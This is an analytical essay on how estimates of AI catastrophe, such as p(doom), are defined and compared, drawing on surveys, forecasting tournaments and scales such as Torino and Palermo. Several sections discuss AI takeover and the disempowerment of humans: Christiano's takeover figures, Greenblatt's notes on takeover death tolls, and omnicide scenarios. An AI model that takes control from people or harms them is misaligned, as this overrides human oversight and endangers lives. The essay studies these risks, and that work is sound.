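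GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and also did not explain how later ones might wipe people out. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied to Coxon's televised suggestion that humanity might be gone in five years. He argued that people who predict extinction have never explained convincingly how even hostile, superintelligent machines would kill every person. This is a fair challenge to Coxon and Hubinger, but it matters less to Marks's claim, because AIs could take permanent control without killing everyone.

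### What counts as "similarly bad"?

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found Marks's phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes would be similarly bad. Marks doesn't specify any in the post, and the phrase "extinction-level bad outcomes" near the end is no clearer. Unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment are the obvious candidates, but people disagree about how bad either would be.

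Benthall uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, an exposure (the value of what could be lost) and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In extinction, the exposure is every human life. If people survive but AI dominates them, the exposure is something else, such as their freedom. A listener who hears a single probability covering both outcomes therefore can't tell what she stands to lose.

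Benthall also questions what it means for AI to be the cause. If somebody uses AI to design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, just as it would be if a human biologist had designed it. Anyone who gives a figure for AI risk has to decide whether to include such deaths.

### Christiano's separate answers

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, published a list of probabilities because people often asked him for a single one. He gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, accounted for 9. He gave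 a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years.

These chances overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes two or three times. The table splits them into outcomes that don't overlap, following how Christiano reached his total of 46 per cent.

| Outcome | Chance | Part of the 22% for takeover? | Part of the 20% for mass death? | Part of the 46% for a damaged future? |
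|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans live | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| People ruin the future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

Most people survive in outcomes that account for 26 of the 46 percentage points. Christiano could honestly have answered "22", "20" or "46" when someone asked for his p(doom).

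The list contains no probability of extinction in the strict sense. "Most humans" means more than half, so Christiano's chance of extinction within the ten years could be anything up to 20 per cent. He estimates that half of takeovers would kill most people. That is a probability, whereas Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die in a takeover is an average share of people killed.

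Christiano's list is careful but not entirely consistent. When he adds up the 46 per cent, he calls the 9 points for mass death without a takeover "extinction", and he treats all 9 as irreversible, although the survivors of some wars might rebuild. He warned that his numbers were rough, and that on different days he might say 33, 50 or 66 per cent for the same thing. That spread is wider than the gap between 20 and 46, but the gap would remain even if his opinions were steady, because the two numbers refer to different events.

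Later writers have often kept only the largest number. Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46 per cent just after citing a survey's "mean 14.4% extinction risk", though they warn that definitions of doom vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a Wikipedia list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which covers any "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

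When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano described a danger of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and put the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In 2023 he had also put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15 per cent, with no deadline. The two events are similar, but the newer estimate is far more alarming because it covers only three years.

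Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". Semafor reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), although his wording allows for billions of survivors.

### Surveys that join extinction to disempowerment

The most widely quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the group's 2023 survey. Three versions of one question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent who got the question saw only one version. A separate question asked respondents to assume that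 high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100 per cent among several kinds of long-run impact, from good to bad.

| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
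| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

A respondent who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance and disempowerment 14 per cent would answer the first question with 15 per cent, and so would one who gave extinction 15 per cent and disempowerment zero. The averages can't show how many respondents of each kind there were, yet in the caption to their table, Grace and colleagues call these results the probability "that AI causes human extinction". Grey and Segerie's 14.4 per cent "extinction risk" is the mean for the 100-year version.

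Some of the differences between the rows are also the opposite of what the questions imply. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, but its median was twice as high. Naming a particular route to disaster may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The last question covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that the technology exists, which should raise the answers, but its mean was the lowest. Respondents may have given disaster a lower probability because they had to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes.

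Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. The AI researchers probably have steadier opinions, but a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys could easily come from the wording.

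AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. When AlexChalk asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results "should be out soon." Studies from 2026 still use the 2023 figures for comparison.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted form of the first question before hearing the speakers. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the question they answered offered ranges instead of a blank space and added "unimpeded" in brackets, so the gap doesn't show that opinion has shifted.

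In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25 per cent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Organisers had invited leading figures in the field, so most respondents presumably already thought such risks were serious. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, and respondents interpreted it differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call humanity disempowered as long as humans' considered preferences still shaped the future, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

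Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question, word for word. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

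### Surveys that count deaths

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and an extinction as humanity dying out or falling below 5,000 people. The table gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes each, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar.

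| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. Someone who held both of their median views for 2100 would expect AI to kill at least 3.9 per cent of people on average. Extinction contributes 3 per cent, and the 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe short of extinction contributes at least 0.9 per cent, because such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of people. The AI Impacts answers can't be used this way, because disempowerment may not kill anyone.

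The choice of event can change which hazard looks worse. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI. But they gave nuclear weapons a 0.074 per cent chance of causing extinction by then, about a fifth of the chance they gave AI.

Both definitions leave out permanent disempowerment if people stay alive. Some teams in the tournament argued that extinction was unlikely because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. This is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it is little evidence about whether those people would still control their future.

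In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about catastrophes defined in almost the same way. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of people at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030. If progress is rapid, the chances are 5 and 10 per cent. The tournament's 12 per cent for 2100 was not conditional on the speed of progress, so the newer figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

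The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050. A journalist could accurately report that these experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 62 per cent or at 5 per cent, depending on whether "disaster" meant 50 deaths or about 800 million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked 272 experts for the chance of each of several levels of harm.

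### All, almost all or most

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines "omnicide" as an event in which "all or almost all humans are killed", but gives no number for "almost all". If 99 per cent is enough, 80 million people could survive an omnicide, and on Rodriguez's analysis their descendants would probably survive too. Elsewhere, the paper describes the outcomes as ones in which "most or all" humans die, which could leave nearly four billion people alive.

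The definition of omnicide deliberately excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so if everyone stopped having children, humanity would go extinct without an omnicide. A war that left 80 million survivors could count as an omnicide even though humanity would not be extinct.

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In one of their stories, machines gradually cover farmland with solar panels because food is less profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve, though nobody intended it. In another, a robotics company releases a deadly pathogen during a war with governments. Someone who counts only AIs turning on humanity as doom would leave both stories out of their p(doom), while the general AI Impacts question would include them.

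### Which figures can be compared

The 2022 and 2023 answers to the first AI Impacts question are directly comparable because the wording was identical and the respondents came from similar groups. The median was 5 per cent both times, and the mean rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. The 2022 tournament used the same definitions for superforecasters and experts, and for AI and nuclear weapons, so those forecasts can also be compared.

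We can still find a disagreement by comparing estimates for different events, if one event includes the other. If AI kills everyone by 2036, more than 10 per cent of people will have died within some five-year period before 2050. Anyone who gives the first event more than a 10 per cent chance, as Hubinger does, must therefore give the second at least as high a chance. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave the second event a 5 per cent chance, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger is thus much more pessimistic than that expert, and the different definitions make the gap look smaller than it is.

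This reasoning works in only one direction. Amodei's 25 per cent for things going really badly sets no minimum for the probability of extinction. Christiano's 46 per cent can't be compared with the researchers' 5 per cent, because it includes ways of ruining the future that some researchers might not consider as severe as extinction. His 22 per cent for takeover is closer to their question, but he said a takeover need not be an objectively terrible future.

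Two people can give comparable figures that are both badly wrong. Shendruk objects that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but listeners can still learn from a guess what someone believes, provided they know which event it is about.

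Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much the event matters. The study brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and the two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Jhrosenberg, a member of the research team, explained that "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion (about a hundredth of today's) or its population stayed below one million.

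The researchers also asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, in which AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI might do people great harm, but doubted it would happen by 2100 or be as bad as the first definition required.

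## Do vague severity words lead people to wrong conclusions?

Most people learn about expert forecasts from news stories, which have to shorten long definitions to a sentence. In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts estimated how much harm AI might do by September 2030. Both the study and its news coverage are public, so anyone can compare how they use the word "catastrophic".

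### How "catastrophic" became "millions"

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage to a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

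The highest average chance of a catastrophe was 21.5 per cent, for harm from AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. This figure assumed that governments and companies took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it fell to 12 per cent.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by giving one-in-five odds that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm that "could kill millions". That sentence mentions deaths but not the other ways to qualify. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count towards the 21.5 per cent, and so would a bloodless but permanent global dictatorship. The researchers did not split the figure by type of harm, so the experts' average chance of more than a million deaths could be anything up to 21.5 per cent. If two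 thirds of the figure came from outcomes that met only the other tests, the chance of that many deaths would be about 7 per cent.

Axios gave the full definition further down, and "could" softens the opening line. It is plausible that the story misled some readers, but nobody appears to have tested what they came away believing. Axios also listed five risks and wrongly said that their chances all stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions. Two of them, competitive dynamics and false information, did not. The experts put competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, at 7 per cent.

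MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary for the public, also uses the word before defining it. Its first takeaway is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes". A reader who treated the 18 risks as independent, each with a 10 per cent chance, would calculate an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). The researchers warn against combining the figures this way in a footnote, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

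Comparing the 21.5 per cent figure with other forecasts is just as risky. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.35 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, about a sixtieth as high. But the tournament counted only disasters that killed more than a tenth of humanity, so financial losses or harm to democracy alone could not qualify. The two groups of experts may disagree, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

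### What the five levels hide

The researchers acknowledge that the kinds of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad. They suggest permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to more than one million. They also say experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

The table gives the scale for deaths and financial losses. The researchers call it a severity scale, although it also depends on how many people are harmed.

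| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

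The "severe" level runs from about a hundred deaths, where "substantial" stops, to a million. The Riyadh aircraft fire, which killed 301 people, would be at the same level as a famine that killed 900,000. The top level is nearly as wide, running from just over a million deaths to human extinction.

The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that each year. The change left a gap between the top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. If the researchers had kept the lower threshold, the same experts, with the same beliefs, would presumably have reported higher chances of catastrophe.

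Turning severity levels into scores can also mislead, as Axios's list shows. The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and ranked the risks by average score, and Axios presented the top five as the risks with the highest potential for catastrophe. But an average score treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. The list included false information, which had a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe without new precautions, but left out AI misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, which had about a 17 per cent chance.

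### A grid that ranks risks backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and categories of severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such grids can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

A small grid shows the problem. Suppose a planner rates a disaster's probability and the share of people it would kill, calling each high if it is above 50 per cent and low otherwise. The disaster gets low priority if both are low, medium priority if only one is high, and high priority if both are high.

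| Disaster | Chance that it happens | Share killed if it does | Priority | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 40% | 35% | Low | 14% |
| Epidemic | 65% | 10% | Medium | 6.5% |
| War | 10% | 65% | Medium | 6.5% |

The planner would deal with the epidemic and the war before the famine, although the famine has more than twice the expected deaths of either. Someone who especially dreads large death tolls might still put the war first, but would have no reason to put the epidemic ahead of the famine.

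In all three rows, the chance and the share killed add up to 75 per cent. For any set of disasters with that property, every low-priority disaster has more expected deaths than every medium-priority one, so a planner who relied on the grid would do worse than one who tossed a coin. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Such cases can arise when more severe disasters are less likely, which is common among real hazards.

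Adding more categories makes the errors smaller but can't remove them all, because disasters with equal expected deaths lie along a slanting curve on the grid, while the borders between cells are vertical and horizontal. Cox's proof shows that these errors can happen, but not how often they lead planners to make bad choices. A planner who kept the original numbers beside the grid could spot the famine at once.

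### Does a worse outcome make "unlikely" sound more likely?

A matrix at least keeps likelihood and severity separate. In ordinary speech, they may affect each other, so that "an unlikely catastrophe" suggests a different probability from "an unlikely shower". Psychologists have tested this for decades, with conflicting results.

In an early test, *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when describing a "slight chance" of, for example, warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. People at first gave lower estimates for more serious conditions, perhaps because they assumed these were rarer. When Weber and Hilton told them that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity up to a point, then fell for life-threatening conditions.

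*Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) reported an experiment with 152 science students in Boston. Half played a television forecaster and chose words to describe a 10 per cent chance of either a devastating hurricane or a few snow flurries. They tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane. The other half were told that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities. The most common answer was 1 to 10 per cent for the hurricane and 10 to 33 per cent for the flurries.

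Patt and Schrag reasoned that if speakers exaggerate the chance of terrible events and listeners expect them to, the listeners can correct for it and end up with roughly the right number. But when a scientific body gives "unlikely" a fixed meaning, its scientists stop exaggerating while the public keeps discounting what they say. The public would then take the worst dangers too lightly.

The experiment had a weakness, though. The students may have thought hurricanes were rarer in Boston than September flurries, regardless of how severe they considered either one. Harris and Corner addressed this in 2011 by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. In one scenario, a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some participants learned that it would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs protected the island. Those told the island would disappear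 gave higher probabilities. This is better evidence than the hurricane comparison, and it suggests the opposite effect, that people take the same words to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

Professionals seem to do something similar when they choose the words. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They gave each professional the numerical chance of some damage and asked for a warning on a matrix with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. The professionals tended to choose a higher likelihood for severe damage than for minor damage with the same numerical chance. The matrix let them report severity separately, so they didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to convey it.

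The effect varied between countries. It appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in the first study, and in Indonesia and Vietnam but not the Philippines or Malaysia in the second. When Liefgreen and colleagues used each person's own rating of how severe the damage was, they found the pattern in every country. Few of the professionals seemed to know they were doing it. When asked to choose openly between the two approaches, only 17 to 32 per cent, depending on the country, endorsed raising the likelihood for severe damage.

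In the second study, the same people also translated warnings back into numbers. Overall, they gave higher numbers for the same likelihood category when the damage was severe. This is the opposite of Patt and Schrag's symmetry. A forecaster may call a 20 per cent chance of a flood "medium" because the flood would be deadly, and a colleague may then read "medium" as a higher chance than usual for the same reason.

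An unsure forecaster has some reason to exaggerate the likelihood of a flood, because a missed warning can do far more harm than a false alarm. But false alarms harm some people more than others. A hospital and a market trader may want to act at different probabilities, and neither can do so reliably if the forecaster has already raised the likelihood.

These studies show that severity can change how people use and understand words for probability. The direction of the effect is less certain, especially for the gravest outcomes. The most severe case in Weber and Hilton's experiment was a cancer, and in Harris and Corner's it was the loss of an island, so we can only guess how people would read "an unlikely extinction".

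### Readers with the definitions in front of them

Publishing a definition does not ensure that readers use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as below 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers in Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC had meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the official definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

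Without numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 per cent, more than three times the official maximum. With numbers it was 17 per cent, still above the maximum. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Across all the terms, 53 per cent of answers fell outside the official ranges without numbers and 41 per cent with them. A separate table of definitions helped only slightly.

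Some of the error may come from how the sentences were written. Half of those with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as "heatwaves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent." A reader who lost track of the negatives might answer with a high number despite understanding the word.

The pattern for "very likely" cannot be explained that way, and it is widespread. Budescu's team repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people put "very likely" at around 70 per cent. Putting numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

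Medicine has the same problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers to words for probability, and "rare" averaged 10 per cent. In European guidance on the side effects of medicines, "rare" means at most one patient in a thousand. Official definitions also differ from each other. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent, the range used in the experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). A 15 per cent chance is therefore "very unlikely" by their definition, but not by the one climate scientists use.

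All of these experiments concern words for probability. None of them measured how many deaths people imagine when they hear "catastrophic", or whose survival they think of when they hear "survivable". People probably agree no more about those words, whose official definitions range from 50 deaths to two billion, than they do about probability words, but that is an inference from these experiments, not something they tested.

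One result from Illinois comes closer: the readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of "the most extreme hot nights" affected how people read "likely". But the sentences differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that describing an event vaguely can distort how people read its probability.

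### When the number is exact and still has little effect

Replacing "catastrophic" with a death toll would remove one source of confusion, but people respond weakly to growing death tolls, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 experiment, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people a year and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

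In another of their experiments, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000. The participants knew exactly how many people would live, but the proportion seems to have mattered more to them.

In a better-known study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more than twice as much to a named, hungry girl as to a campaign that described hunger among millions. But Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the comparison in 2023 with a larger sample and found no such difference.

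The grant and refugee experiments measured how much people value saving lives, not what they believe about the size of a disaster. Someone can know that two billion deaths are forty times as many as 50 million and still feel much the same about both. Exact numbers won't change that, but a person or a government can use them to calculate the difference in scale that feelings don't reflect.

### Would more precision change what anyone does?

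Vague words also have defenders. The climate panel chose words partly because its authors disagreed about the numbers, and Patt and Schrag point out that the panel might otherwise have left a danger out altogether. This is a fair reason to avoid a single, falsely exact figure, but a weaker reason to avoid a range, such as 10 to 40 per cent, which can cover the differing estimates and show how far apart they are.

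Another defence of vague severity words is that the details make little difference to what people should do. In his Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people probably shouldn't change their actions much. He says the same about whether the chance that a takeover causes extinction is 10 or 90 per cent. Greenblatt gives careful numbers himself and isn't defending vagueness, but if he is right, "very bad" is precise enough for someone deciding what to do about AI.

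He is right about many decisions. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. It would prevent 20 million expected deaths if a takeover kills 25 per cent of people, and 72 million if it kills 90 per cent. Almost any affordable programme would be worth its cost either way. A better estimate of the death toll is useful only if it could change someone's choice, and here it couldn't.

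Vague severity words can lead people to wrong conclusions when two good programmes compete for the same money. If the money for the AI programme could instead cut by two percentage points the chance of a pandemic that kills 30 per cent of people, it would prevent 48 million expected deaths. A government that counts only deaths should then choose the pandemic programme if a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people, but choose the AI programme if it would kill 90 per cent.

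Greenblatt can answer that people would lose control of the future in any takeover. If the government considers that loss as bad as the deaths of half of humanity, and expects people to recover fully from the pandemic, preventing a takeover is the higher priority at either death toll. Greenblatt's claim therefore depends on giving the loss of control substantial weight. He assumes that "typical worldviews" do so, but a government responsible for people alive now may give it less.

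The argument is weakest for measures that take effect after a disaster has begun. For example, two disasters might each have an expected death toll of four billion out of the world's eight billion people. The first has an even chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise harms nobody. The second is certain to kill three billion people at once, and another billion will starve the following winter. A food reserve could save nobody in the first disaster but up to a billion people in the second.

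The size of the reserve also depends on the number of survivors. An adult living on grain alone needs roughly 220 kilograms a year to stay alive. Feeding 800 million survivors for a year would take about 175 million tonnes, and feeding three billion would take about 660 million. A planner who knew only that the disaster was "survivable", as the word was used in the Cold War dispute, could not tell which amount to store, or whether the survivors would lack food.

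A sealed refuge for 5,000 people would hardly change the death toll of any global disaster, since it protects fewer than one person in a million. It would be useful mainly if everyone outside died and the people inside could eventually come out and live. A government deciding whether to build it needs to know how likely that is, and can't learn this from the word "catastrophic" or from an expected number of deaths. For a much larger network of fallout shelters, the most important figure is the number of people who would otherwise die of radiation.

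Greenblatt's notes contain a similar case. He thinks failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce those deaths even if they didn't stop an AI from eventually taking over. Stockpiles of masks and vaccines might be one such measure. They wouldn't save anyone if machines boiled the oceans, so their value depends on how people would die as well as how many.

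## How can severity be stated so that others can check it?

Astronomers who track asteroids have agreed on fixed wording for how bad an impact would be. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, mainly to tell the public about possible collisions. The table gives a shortened version of the wording published by CNEOS, the NASA centre that calculates the orbits of near-Earth asteroids.

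| Level | Collision | What the object could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No chance, or effectively none | Also covers objects too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Extremely unlikely | Nothing that calls for public concern |
| 2 | Very unlikely | Nothing that calls for public concern |
| 3 | 1% chance or more | Localised destruction |
| 4 | 1% chance or more | Regional devastation |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain threat | Regional devastation |
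| 6 | Serious but uncertain threat | Global catastrophe |
| 7 | Unprecedented but uncertain threat | Global catastrophe |
| 8 | Certain | Localised destruction |
| 9 | Certain | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Certain | Global climatic catastrophe |

The rating depends on the object's estimated size and its chance of hitting the Earth, so astronomers who agree on both should agree on the level. But the scale gives no death tolls, and even its top level is described vaguely, as a catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it".

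Like a risk matrix, the scale combines likelihood and harm in one rating. An asteroid that is certain to hit an empty desert can be a level 8, while one that might kill billions is at most a 7. The rating does not depend on how soon the impact would happen, although the text for levels 3 and 4 recommends public attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away.

Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* reports that the scale's creator, Richard Binzel of MIT, said its original warnings about very unlikely impacts had frightened people, "the opposite of what was intended." Astronomers revised the wording in 2005. For levels 1 to 4, it now says that new observations will probably bring the rating down to 0.

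### Comparing an asteroid with the usual risk

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the risk people already run from asteroids nobody has found. Its formula, reproduced by Surf Wiki, is

P = log₁₀(p ÷ (f × T))

where p is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the average number of impacts a year with at least that much energy. The formula takes f to be 0.03 × E^(−0.8), with the energy E in megatons of TNT. That gives an impact of one megaton or more every 33 years on average, and one of 100,000 megatons or more every 330,000 years.

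If P is 0, the asteroid's chance of hitting equals the background chance of an impact by an object at least that large over the same years. At −2 its chance is a hundredth of that, and at +2 it is a hundred times that.

Unlike the Torino rating, the Palermo scale takes account of time, but it doesn't measure harm. An 8-megaton asteroid with a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in eight years has nearly the same Palermo value as a 100,000-megaton one with a chance of about 1 in 60,000. The first could destroy a city, while the second, with 12,500 times the energy, could do damage worldwide.

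### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. By 27 January 2025, it had a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 and was rated level 3 on the Torino scale. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), only two asteroids had previously been rated above level 1. One spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and the other, Apophis, spent a week at level 4 in 2004.

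Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* gives the energy of an impact as about 8 megatons, more than 500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Palermo formula gives 0.0057 impacts a year with at least that energy, or one every 176 years. In mid-February 2025 the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background risk over that time was 0.0057 × 7.84, or about 4.5 per cent. The asteroid's own chance of hitting peaked at 3.1 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the background risk. The Palermo value is the logarithm of 0.70, or about −0.16.

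The table repeats the calculation for other dates. The Palermo values are approximate because they are all based on 8 megatons, and astronomers were unsure of the asteroid's size.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level | Share of background risk | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1% | 3 | 22% | −0.65 |
| Mid-February | 3.1% | 3 | 70% | −0.16 |
| 20 February | 1.5% | 3 | 34% | −0.47 |
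| 21 February | 0.36% | 1 | 8% | −1.1 |
| Late February | 0.004% | 0 | 0.09% | −3.0 |

The figure for 21 February comes from a NASA table reprinted by Research & Development World. Even when its estimated chance of impact was highest, 2024 YR4 was less likely to hit the Earth by December 2032 than some other object of that size or larger, based on the average rate of such impacts.

The chance of impact rose before it fell because astronomers were narrowing down the asteroid's path. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter are equally likely and form a line 100 Earth diameters long that includes the Earth. The chance of impact is then 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance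 falls to zero.

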